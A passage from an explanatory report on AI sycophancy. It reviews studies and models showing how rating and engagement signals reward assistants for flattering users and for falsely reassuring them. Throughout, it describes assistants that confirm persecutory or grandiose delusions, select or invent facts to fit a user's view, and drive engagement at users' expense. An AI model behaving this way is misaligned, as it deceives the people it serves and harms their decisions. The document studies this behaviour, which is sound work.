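Users in these conversations usually asked for validation, received it, added to the belief and asked again, so the potential distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on. This pattern strengthened frightening beliefs as well as flattering ones. In one group of severe cases, the assistant treated technical glitches and workplace encounters as proof that people were persecuting the user. In another, it confirmed users' belief that they were prophets or divine beings.

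To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The researchers compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had at least moderate potential for distortion. They also looked separately at conversations with signs that distortion had actually happened.

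| Type of conversation | Thumbs-up rate compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a distorted value judgment or taken a distorted action | Substantially lower |

The contrast between beliefs and actions is the most important result for the shop owner. Some users who had adopted false beliefs acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or cancelling subscriptions. Some lost money or became isolated, but most still believed what the assistant had told them. Users who showed signs of distorted action had often sent a message the assistant wrote for them, perhaps to a partner or relative, and regretted it. They could see that it didn't sound like them or had made things worse.

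A person who holds a false belief thinks it is true. If a business owner borrows money because an AI's answer convinced her that trade will pick up, she has no reason yet to rate the answer poorly. Even when the money runs out, she may blame the weather, so a delayed rating helps only if she recognises what went wrong.

Part of the contrast may come from how the study identified these cases. It counted users' statements of regret as a sign of distorted action, and people who regret taking advice are likely to rate it poorly. Signs of an adopted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who say that are likely to press thumbs-up. The low ratings for actions therefore don't show that users notice most bad actions, because the study could easily have missed someone who sent a harmful message and never regretted it. But it did find people who had acted on false beliefs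 and remained grateful for them, and such feedback would mislead training.

The higher ratings for potentially distorting conversations also have several possible explanations. Sharma and colleagues warn that each rating applied to the whole conversation, so the user may have been rewarding something other than the distorting answers. They couldn't compare those answers with alternatives, and a user who liked a validating conversation might have preferred a kind and accurate one. People who rate conversations are also a self-selected group.

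Timing could also explain some of the difference. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with potential for distortion also became more common, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore tended to come from a period when users were giving higher ratings overall, so comparing them with the average for the whole period could overstate their popularity by up to about four percentage points. The researchers did find the same pattern across different subjects, so a shift towards more personal topics is unlikely to explain it.

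### Whether a preference model shares users' tastes

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used a model to write 3,600 conversations in which a poor answer might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from an assistant told to validate users and make decisions for them.

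For each of the 360, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers without those instructions, and another model judged which ones supported the distortion. The researchers then used the preference model for best-of-$N$ selection. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share that supported the distortion. For comparison, they repeated the selection with two artificial scorers, one that always avoided such answers and one that always chose them.

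The preference model didn't strongly favour distorting answers, which is reassuring compared with the thumbs data, but it didn't reliably reject them either. The judging model also sometimes gave different judgements on answers with no apparent difference, which would make any real effect harder to detect.

Many of the answers it counted as harmful were not false. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the assistant to decide what she should do. An answer that told her to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes, scored 0.838. An answer that gave much the same advice but left the decision to her scored −0.139. Preferring the direct answer seems reasonable here, and is little evidence of whether the preference model would favour a comforting lie.

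If the preference model is equally neutral about false reassurance, it can't offset another reward that favours false reassurance. A developer who added users' thumbs-up ratings to such a model's scores would rely on the remaining rewards, such as those for correctness, to keep the assistant honest. Developers can't yet use those rewards to check a forecast like the shop owner's.

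## Optimising for return visits and user choice

A thumbs-up at least requires the shop owner to decide that an answer was good. A developer who instead counts how often she comes back doesn't ask for that judgement. When she opens the app at eleven at night because she is worried, the visit counts in the assistant's favour, even if she wishes the next morning that she had gone to bed.

Engagement data have an advantage over ratings because every user either returns or doesn't, while most never rate anything. But a developer who treats return visits as a record of what people want has to assume that people do what they want to do. Economists call this assumption revealed preference.

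*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the chips, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or can't stop eating them and hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

### Users with inconsistent preferences

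In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. It can still fail because it observes what users do, not how much they benefit.

Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever she has just seen, and a reflective self, which plans ahead. If the last item appealed to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit at all, taking into account that she may find it hard to leave.

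The model treats each return as a considered choice, which doesn't suit a shop owner who comes back every night out of worry. It fits her better if the whole winter is one session and each evening's conversation is one item. In the autumn she decides, with a clear head, to start asking the assistant about the shop. After that, a soothing conversation can bring her back the next night by reflex.

Let $v$ be what an evening is worth to her while she still has something to learn, and $W$ what she would get from spending it some other way. After each evening there is a chance $q$ that she still has something to learn, and a chance $p$ that she will come back on impulse whether she has or not. (These letters have nothing to do with the chances of recovery in earlier formulas.) The expected number of evenings $T$ and her expected net benefit $S$ are

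$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the useful evenings. The second covers the evenings after she has learned all she can, on each of which she loses $W$. If $S$ would be negative, she never starts.

With invented values of $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.75$, she has four useful evenings on average, and the rest depends on $p$:

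| Chance of returning on impulse | Evenings | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she never starts) | 0 |

A developer who sees only the number of evenings will think each step down to the fourth row is an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when $p$ is the only thing a platform can change, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Slightly beyond that value she stops using the assistant, so the developer sees steady growth followed by a sudden collapse.

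The collapse happens only if the owner foresees how hard it will be to stop. In the last row, an owner who doesn't foresee this would still start, spend 13 evenings with the assistant and end up 5 units worse off than if she had never opened it.

Kleinberg and colleagues also find that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, it either has a stronger impulsive pull or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less each time. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant could do the same by spreading its advice about the lease over ten evenings worth 1.2 each. The owner would come back more than twice as often as in the table's first row and get half the benefit, with no impulsive pull involved.

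More engagement can also be good for her. If the assistant has more to teach her, $q$ rises, and so do her visits and her benefit. Some impulsive pull may also be worth having if it comes with something she values. Suppose a soothing evening also helps her sleep, so that $v = 2 + p$. Her benefit is then highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 5 rather than 4. Engagement is a good guide to welfare when nothing on offer has much impulsive pull and everything is worth about the same.

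The model probably understates the harm of false reassurance. A wasted evening takes up only the owner's time, whereas a false forecast may also persuade her to borrow against her house. On the other hand, Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare. Brunnermeier and Parker would also count the calm she feels at night, and under their view some of the extra evenings aren't wasted. It's impossible to tell from her visits which view is right, just as it's impossible to tell from raters' choices alone what raters want.

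Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a platform could find out whether people are using it by choice or on impulse. It could ask them how much they wanted to use it. If the owner wanted to spend four evenings and spent seven, the difference of three implies a $p$ of 0.75. It could insert breaks and see who leaves, because people who were staying on impulse will tend to go. It could also count visits as well as time spent, since in the model a visit is a considered decision.

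The last check would fail for the anxious owner because her visits are themselves impulsive. The survey might also fail if she receives it just after the assistant has told her that trade will pick up.

### Evidence from Twitter

There is direct evidence that engagement and considered preference can diverge, but it comes from a social feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether someone would reply or linger for two minutes. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to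 see tweets like each one.

Users liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than the chronological set's political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their feed.

The ranked feed wasn't especially comforting, either. Its tweets expressed much more anger, and reading them left people angrier, sadder and more anxious, as well as happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because a platform testing for return visits would favour pleasant content. So optimising for engagement can favour whatever provokes a reaction, whether or not it is comforting.

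The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by what each person said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The resulting feed was calmer but may also have confirmed more of what people already believed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger pool might do better. An AI developer who replaced engagement with surveys could have the same problem, because people may say they want comforting answers.

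The sizes of these effects don't carry over to assistants. A feed selects from posts that strangers wrote for an audience, and angry posts attract replies, while an assistant answers one person's question in private. Twitter's algorithm predicted reactions to individual posts, whereas developers mostly describe using engagement to compare whole versions of an assistant. Milli and colleagues also didn't measure whether the tweets were true.

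### Choosing between assistants

For assistants, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which people try one or more and then say which they prefer or how much they liked them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which each participant described a personal situation and sent three messages about it to each of three assistants. All three ran on GPT-4o, and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected if people had chosen at random. Neither the topic nor the order of the assistants made a significant difference.

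People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than others to say that their assistant understood them, but not more likely to say that its advice was more useful. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

These choices don't quite match what people say they want from AI. In another of the paper's experiments, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support. They valued understanding and validation far more from friends and family than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both.

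The same paper reports a three-week experiment in which participants given an assistant had 12 conversations each. By the end, those with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to people close to them. Feeling understood was the only reaction that grew from session to session, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. Statistically, feeling understood accounted for more than half of the difference from the neutral assistant, while feeling more certain didn't explain it. People with the sycophantic assistant were no less likely to drop out than the others. Because the researchers paid participants to return, the experiment measured how much people wanted to come back but not whether they would have done so unpaid.

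Cheng and colleagues also found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic assistant were more eager to keep using it. Fortune (2026) reports that the difference was 13% in a study with 2,400 participants.

The policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain suggest that this preference has a limit, because participants did not rate the versions told to flatter detectably higher than the ordinary one. All four versions ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and each participant discussed three questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The table shows how much lower participants rated the version told to put accuracy first. Ratings were on five-point scales, and the differences are statistically adjusted.

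| Rating | Compared with the ordinary version | Compared with the mildly sycophantic version | Compared with the strongly sycophantic version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect | 0.78 lower | 0.71 lower | 0.81 lower |
| Satisfaction | 0.64 lower | 0.47 lower | 0.52 lower |

People also trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one, by about half a point.

Extra flattery may have gained nothing because the ordinary version was already very agreeable. On a set of two-option opinion questions, the ordinary version agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. Answers that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a small difference that a company would detect in a test on millions of users.

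Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how many messages people exchanged with each version. This is weak evidence about engagement, because participants were told to complete at least four exchanges and advised to stop after six or seven.

In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with an assistant's feedback. Those with the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. But the finished emails scored about the same when a model graded them blind to which assistant had helped. On this fairly easy task, frank feedback didn't produce visibly better emails, which might have made up for its being less pleasant.

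### Comfort, understanding or courtesy

The simplest explanation for the accurate version's low ratings is that it was brusque. Naveed and Fain instructed it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws even when nobody had asked, while they instructed the sycophantic versions to be warm. They acknowledge that they can't separate people's reaction to disagreement from their reaction to its tone.

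The choice experiment with 500 people controlled tone better, because all three assistants had the same instructions about it. But a second model edited the neutral assistant's answers to remove validating or affirming language, and may have removed some ordinary politeness too. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately. According to The Decoder, a warm style made no significant difference to how much people thought they were at fault, though it had a moderate effect on their moral trust in the assistant. So politeness probably explains some of the approval, but is unlikely to explain all the effects of agreement.

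People said being understood was the reason for their choice, and the three-week experiment supports this. But being understood is hard to separate from being agreed with, because someone who is sure she is right tends to feel that a listener who disagrees hasn't understood her. People can also be wrong about why they chose something.

There is much less evidence for comfort in this report's sense. None of these experiments varied whether people got good or bad news about something they hoped for, and few people have much at stake in a discussion of single-use plastics. People who choose an agreeable assistant also may not think they are giving up accuracy. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political conversations in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly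 biased.

A better experiment would give the shop owner two equally polite assistants. Both would describe her position accurately and acknowledge how hard the year has been, but one would forecast recovery and the other failure. If she were equally willing to continue with either, a developer could give her what she wants without telling her anything false. If she still preferred the hopeful one, that would be evidence that she wants comfort. For now, the best-supported explanation is that people want to be understood, and an assistant can satisfy much of that wish while giving a bleak forecast.

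### Selection without training on user data

Users' preferences can make assistants more reassuring even if no developer trains on anything users do. Suppose two companies start with equal numbers of users and never change their assistants. One assistant gives false reassurance in 60% of conversations like the owner's, and the other in 20%. The first keeps 90% of its users each month and the second 85%, and new users split between them in proportion to their current user numbers.

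The odds that a user has the more reassuring assistant grow by a factor of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, each month. That assistant has about 67% of users after one year and about 80% after two. Over those two years, the share of these conversations that contain false reassurance rises from 40% to about 52%, although neither assistant has changed.

The arithmetic is the same as in training, where each unit of optimisation pressure multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer. Here the number of months replaces $\beta$, and $\ln(0.90/0.85) \approx 0.057$ replaces the reward gap. Selection can also happen inside one company. A developer that builds several versions of an assistant and releases the one users return to most, as OpenAI did with HH, is doing best-of-$N$ selection on whole assistants. The differences in how much these versions reassure people may be purely accidental.

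Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it drives engagement (quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust*, 2026).

The strength of this pressure in practice is uncertain, since none of these experiments followed people as they moved between real products. People also choose assistants for their price, speed and skill at coding, and reassurance may have little effect on which one they use. If Naveed and Fain's ceiling is real, an assistant that became much blunter than today's would lose users to competitors, but one that flattered more would gain few. An owner whose shop closes in the spring may well abandon the assistant that told her it would recover, but she will have counted as a loyal user all winter.

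Some companies now let users pick an assistant's personality in the settings menu, so users can select a sycophantic one directly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* argues that such options are unlikely to be enough on their own, because most people in its choice experiment picked the sycophantic assistant even after briefly trying the alternatives.

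## What repeated reassurance does to a user's beliefs

Suppose the shop owner keeps using the assistant that reassures her and asks it about the shop every few evenings all winter. She will probably become more hopeful, and the obvious explanation is that she wants to be. Two recent papers show that someone with no preference about the answer could also become very sure of a falsehood, just by treating the assistant's answers as ordinary evidence.

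### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a person who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but is wrong about where her evidence comes from. She starts with some data $d_0$, forms a hypothesis $h^*$ and tells the assistant what it is. An unbiased assistant would ignore the hypothesis and give her an example of how things really are. A sycophantic one gives her an example of how things would be if $h^*$ were true. She takes this example, $d_1$, for an ordinary observation and updates her belief in each hypothesis $h$ by

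$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0).$$

This would be correct if $d_1$ came from the world. But $d_1$ came from her own guess, so it tells her nothing new.

Batista and Griffiths prove that if people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, their average belief doesn't change over the exchange. Each person, however, becomes more and more certain. Suppose a hundred owners of failing shops each give recovery a 20% chance. About twenty tell the assistant they expect to recover, and the other eighty say they expect to fail. After enough conversations, the average is still 20%, but the twenty are almost certain of recovery and the eighty of failure, though none of them has learned anything about her own shop.

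An agreeing assistant gives shop owners evidence typical of a recovering shop, whatever they tell it. If a hundred owners kept using it, it would eventually convince all of them that their shops were recovering.

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a puzzle the psychologist Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. People tend to guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers are even. Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule, and they guessed again. There were three rounds, so participants saw only two new sequences.

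| How the AI chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which numbers to choose, it had about the same effect as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers. Comfort can't explain these results, because nobody has a reason to hope that the rule is "up by two".

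Discovery rates did not differ significantly between people whose guesses the AI confirmed and those whose guesses it contradicted. Contradiction may not help much if people replace one narrow guess with another. The sequence 2-8-14, for example, rules out "up by two" but suggests "up by equal steps". People who saw random sequences were also more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed), so the measured gap in confidence may be somewhat inaccurate. The task also took only about five minutes, with nothing at stake. The owner has much more to lose, but she can also check what the assistant tells her against a year of sales figures.

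### Whether true facts or warnings are enough

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations about a question with two possible answers. Applied to the shop, the question is whether it will recover, and the truth is that it won't. Each round has four steps:

1. The owner states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of recovery, she says she expects it 70% of the time.
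2. The assistant looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to recovery.
3. An impartial assistant picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the assistant is impartial.

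The assistant replies sycophantically with probability $\pi$ and impartially otherwise. Each user starts 50% confident in the false answer. For each value of $\pi$, Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became at least 99% confident in the false answer, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

Users almost never spiral into the false belief with an impartial assistant. Each fact shifts their odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user would have to see twelve more misleading facts than correct ones, which happens to fewer than one in a hundred. When every reply is sycophantic, half of users spiral into the false belief and the other half become sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they stated first. Even when each reply has a 10% chance of being sycophantic ($\pi = 0.1$), spirals are significantly more common than with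 an impartial assistant. An assistant that makes up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, causes fewer spirals than a sycophantic one.

Chandra and colleagues found that limiting the assistant to true facts made spirals less common but didn't prevent them, because the assistant can still choose which truth to report. If the owner says she expects recovery, a fully sycophantic assistant can show her a hopeful fact whenever at least one of the two is hopeful, which is 64% of the time. If she says she expects failure, she sees a hopeful fact only 16% of the time. So once she is nearly sure of recovery, most of the facts she sees support that belief. With these settings and no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood.

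With one change, Chandra and colleagues' model can cover an assistant that always picks the hopeful fact, a case they didn't simulate. The owner then sees hopeful facts 64% of the time from the first evening, even if she keeps saying that she is finished. Nearly every owner of a failing shop would become 99% sure of recovery within a hundred rounds. In this model, selective reassurance misleads far more people than selective agreement, because the assistant keeps picking hopeful facts even when a user starts to doubt.

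The study also tested the effect of warning users. An informed user knows how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies, but not what proportion of its replies are sycophantic ($\pi$), so she estimates $\pi$ while working out the answer to her question. Such users spiralled much less often. When most of the assistant's replies were sycophantic, they noticed and stopped trusting it. But for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial assistant, even when the sycophantic assistant could state only true facts. For informed users, the truthful sycophant was more misleading than the one that made things up, probably because selected truths make sycophancy harder to detect.

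Somebody who knows about a bias can still fall for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can win more convictions from a judge who knows exactly how the prosecutor selects the evidence. Suppose a hundred shop owners each have a 30% chance of recovery and will borrow against their houses only if they think the chance is at least 50%. An assistant forecasts recovery for all thirty shops that will recover and for thirty of the seventy that won't, and every owner knows these proportions. An owner who hears the good forecast correctly puts her chances at 50%, so sixty owners borrow, although an accurate assistant would have encouraged only thirty. Thirty of the sixty lose their houses, even though their beliefs were right on average.

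Real users who become suspicious don't always stop, either. Chandra and colleagues mention an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and another man who thought he had made a major mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but carried on.

These simulations show that spirals can happen, but they don't measure how common they are. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, though they report that the pattern doesn't depend much on them. They think real people could resist spirals no better than the ideal reasoner does. That seems too strong to me as a general claim. Their simulated user hears about the question only from the assistant and gives its statements full weight, whereas a real owner counts her takings every night and may half ignore what a chatbot tells her.

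### How three reassurances add up

The effect is easy to calculate for a single owner. Suppose she starts at 50% and believes that the assistant forecasts recovery 80% of the time for shops that will recover and 30% of the time for shops that won't. A forecast of recovery is then 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely if her shop will recover, so it multiplies her odds by 2.7. If she asks on three evenings, gets the same forecast each time and treats the three as independent, the odds become

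$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 19 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of about 95%.

The forecasts probably aren't independent, because they all came from the same model and the same accounts. If the second and third answers only repeat the first, they shouldn't change her belief. If the assistant would have forecast recovery whatever the accounts showed, the first answer shouldn't change it either.

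| Reassurances so far | If each is independent | If later ones repeat the first | If it reassures everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 50% |

She sees only three hopeful answers, which are the same in every column. She can't tell which column applies without knowing what the assistant tells owners whose shops will fail.

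A suspicious owner does better. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant reassures everyone, and a 50% chance that it is as reliable as assumed before and gives independent answers. One reassurance raises her belief to 58%, a second raises it to 60%, and a third lowers it very slightly. By then she thinks there is a 79% chance that the assistant reassures everyone, because such an assistant would give three hopeful answers in a row. Informed users in the simulations had the same protection against an assistant that was sycophantic most of the time. The protection works only if she is willing to treat good news as evidence that the assistant reassures everyone, and an owner who wants the good news has a reason not to.

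### Asking again until the answer is hopeful

Wanting reassurance also affects when she stops asking. Take an assistant that is usually accurate and forecasts recovery for a failing shop only 30% of the time. An owner who mainly wants the truth might ask once. One who wants comfort might ask again after a bleak answer, up to three times, and stop as soon as she hears what she hoped for. If the answers are independent, the chance that she gets her reassurance is

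$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

The assistant is wrong in 30% of its answers, but 66% of such owners leave with the wrong one.

Her belief afterwards depends on whether she counts the answers she didn't like. Suppose she hears two bleak forecasts and then a hopeful one. If she counts all three, using the same 80% and 30% as before, her belief should fall from 50% to about 18%, but if she counts only the last, it rises to 73%. Kunda's limit still applies, so she needs some justification for dropping the first two, but "I explained it badly before" will probably be enough.

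The 66% could be too high, because a model given the same accounts may make the same forecast every time. If it always does, asking again has no effect and the figure stays at 30%. The 66% could also be too low, because the owner may change her question. If she adds that the new café next door is bringing people in, or asks whether things are really so bad, she gives the assistant more to agree with.

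Her search also leaves a misleading record. Suppose she presses thumbs-up on the answer that satisfies her and doesn't rate the others. A hundred owners like her would leave about 66 positive ratings, all for false forecasts, and none for the roughly 153 accurate forecasts they heard. The record is even more misleading if the developer counts an answer as rejected whenever the owner asks again, because 36 of the hundred owners will have turned down at least one accurate answer before accepting a false one. A reward model trained on these data would learn that owners greatly prefer reassurance, which is true of these owners, but the ratings wouldn't show how often the assistant had been right.

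Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, put the motive into an equation. Let $H$ be the log-odds a user gives to a false belief, so that $H = 0$ means she is undecided. For a user with no initial lean either way, their model is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r \sinh H, \qquad a = a_e \, a_f,$$

where $a_e$ is how strongly the assistant echoes her view, $a_f$ is how much she loves flattery, and $r$ is how readily she switches between the two views on her own. The first term pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans, and the second pulls her back towards indecision.

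If $a$ is less than $2r$, the pull is stronger and any small lean fades. If $a$ is greater than $2r$, a small lean grows until the two terms balance. With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is $a = 1$. At $a = 0.8$, she returns to 50%. A slight lean towards the falsehood grows to about 84% at $a = 1.5$ and about 93% at $a = 2.5$.

Ghosh and colleagues multiply the two causes, so doubling the user's love of flattery has the same effect as doubling how much the assistant echoes her, and the loop disappears if either is zero. This conflicts with both rational models, in which people who don't care for flattery can still become certain of something false. Ghosh and colleagues have no data from people, so the multiplication is an assumption. It still seems plausible that her love of flattery makes things worse, since it affects both when she stops asking and which answers she remembers.

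They also suggest a test that users can run themselves. The user starts several new conversations while undecided, leans slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest, and checks whether the assistant supplies conflicting evidence. Like the usual tests that insert an opinion, this should catch an assistant that agrees with everyone but miss one that reassures everyone.

### Experiments on people

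The most direct evidence that sycophantic answers change people's beliefs comes from Cheng and colleagues, in the version of their study that *Science* published in March 2026. They measured how often 11 models affirmed users' past or planned actions, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

Cheng and colleagues' best-known figure, which outlets such as The Decoder repeated, is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On everyday requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the average model about 87% of the time, which is a gap of 48 percentage points and more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would take 39% only to 58%. For the Reddit disputes, they chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong,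 so the human rate is zero by design. The models affirmed 51% of those, and a relative increase from zero has no meaning.

These rates also exclude answers that took no explicit position, which were the majority. GPT-4o affirmed the user in 91% of the advice answers that took a position, but in 19% of all its advice answers. For people, the figures were 39% and 12%. Models still affirmed users more than people did by most ways of counting, but a user who asks for advice is less likely to get open approval than these rates suggest.

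In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict for which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, then read one reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the affirming version on seven-point scales, with the approximate percentage change in brackets.

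| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, in the live chat, where people knew the whole story and cared about it. Participants who got criticism were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in a letter to the other person: 75% did so, compared with 50% of those who got affirmation.

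These conflicts are more relevant to comfort than a number puzzle is, but they don't separate the effects of comfort from those of agreement. Participants were mostly defending themselves, so an affirming answer both comforted them and agreed with them.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The study had no neutral comparison because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the other assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The difference of 1.03 points is therefore between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. The affirming assistant may have made people surer of themselves, or the critical one may have made them doubt themselves while the affirming one changed little. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts,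 so the extra confidence may sometimes have been justified. Each participant also had only one conversation, so the effect of months of reassurance can only be estimated from the models.

The experiments help explain why users don't discount flattery. Participants rated the sycophantic and critical assistants as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026). One reason may be that models rarely told users outright that they were right, and put their approval in neutral, academic-sounding language. When a user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called his behavior unconventional but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In the second experiment, affirmation had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. A business owner may not suspect flattery if her hopeful forecast is written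 in an accountant's measured tone.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. The label didn't warn them that such replies tend to flatter, so this isn't quite a test of the warning that Chandra and colleagues modelled. A more specific warning might work better.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) found similar effects on attitudes and self-image in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Afterwards, participants also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average. They thought the sycophantic answers were better and were more willing to use that AI again. A more extreme attitude isn't necessarily less accurate, but most people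 can't be better than average in the same way, so at least some of this new self-confidence was probably misplaced.

Naveed and Fain's null result on changes of opinion comes from a small study and conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to. An assistant that agrees with people gives them no reason to change their minds. If it affects them, they should keep the same opinion and hold it more firmly, as people did in the number puzzle, and a count of changed opinions would miss that. Naveed and Fain also found that the accurate version left people less confident more often than the ordinary one did. This fits the idea that today's ordinary assistants protect people's confidence from evidence that would otherwise reduce it, but it doesn't directly support the stronger claim that a more flattering assistant makes people more confident than an ordinary one does.

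A hopeful shop owner might finish her conversations with the AI holding the same forecast she started with and still be worse off. She was 60% sure of it and would have checked with an accountant before borrowing, but now she is 90% sure and doesn't check.

### From changed beliefs back to training data

The process reinforces itself only if the owner's stronger belief changes how she judges later answers and those judgements make the next version of the assistant more reassuring. None of the experiments above tests this whole sequence.

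Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing that changed beliefs drive the ratings used to train models. Participants who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were right, rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to return. The researchers suggest that training on such ratings has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, and they cite earlier work on feedback loops in which AI entrenches people's biases. But participants rated the same conversation that had influenced them, so they may have rated it highly because it was pleasant to read rather than because it persuaded them. The researchers also didn't train a model on these ratings.

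The three mathematical models leave this out too, because in each one the user's beliefs change while the assistant's tendency to agree stays fixed. Williams and colleagues did retrain an assistant over several rounds, but on ratings from simulated users whose tastes the researchers had set in advance.

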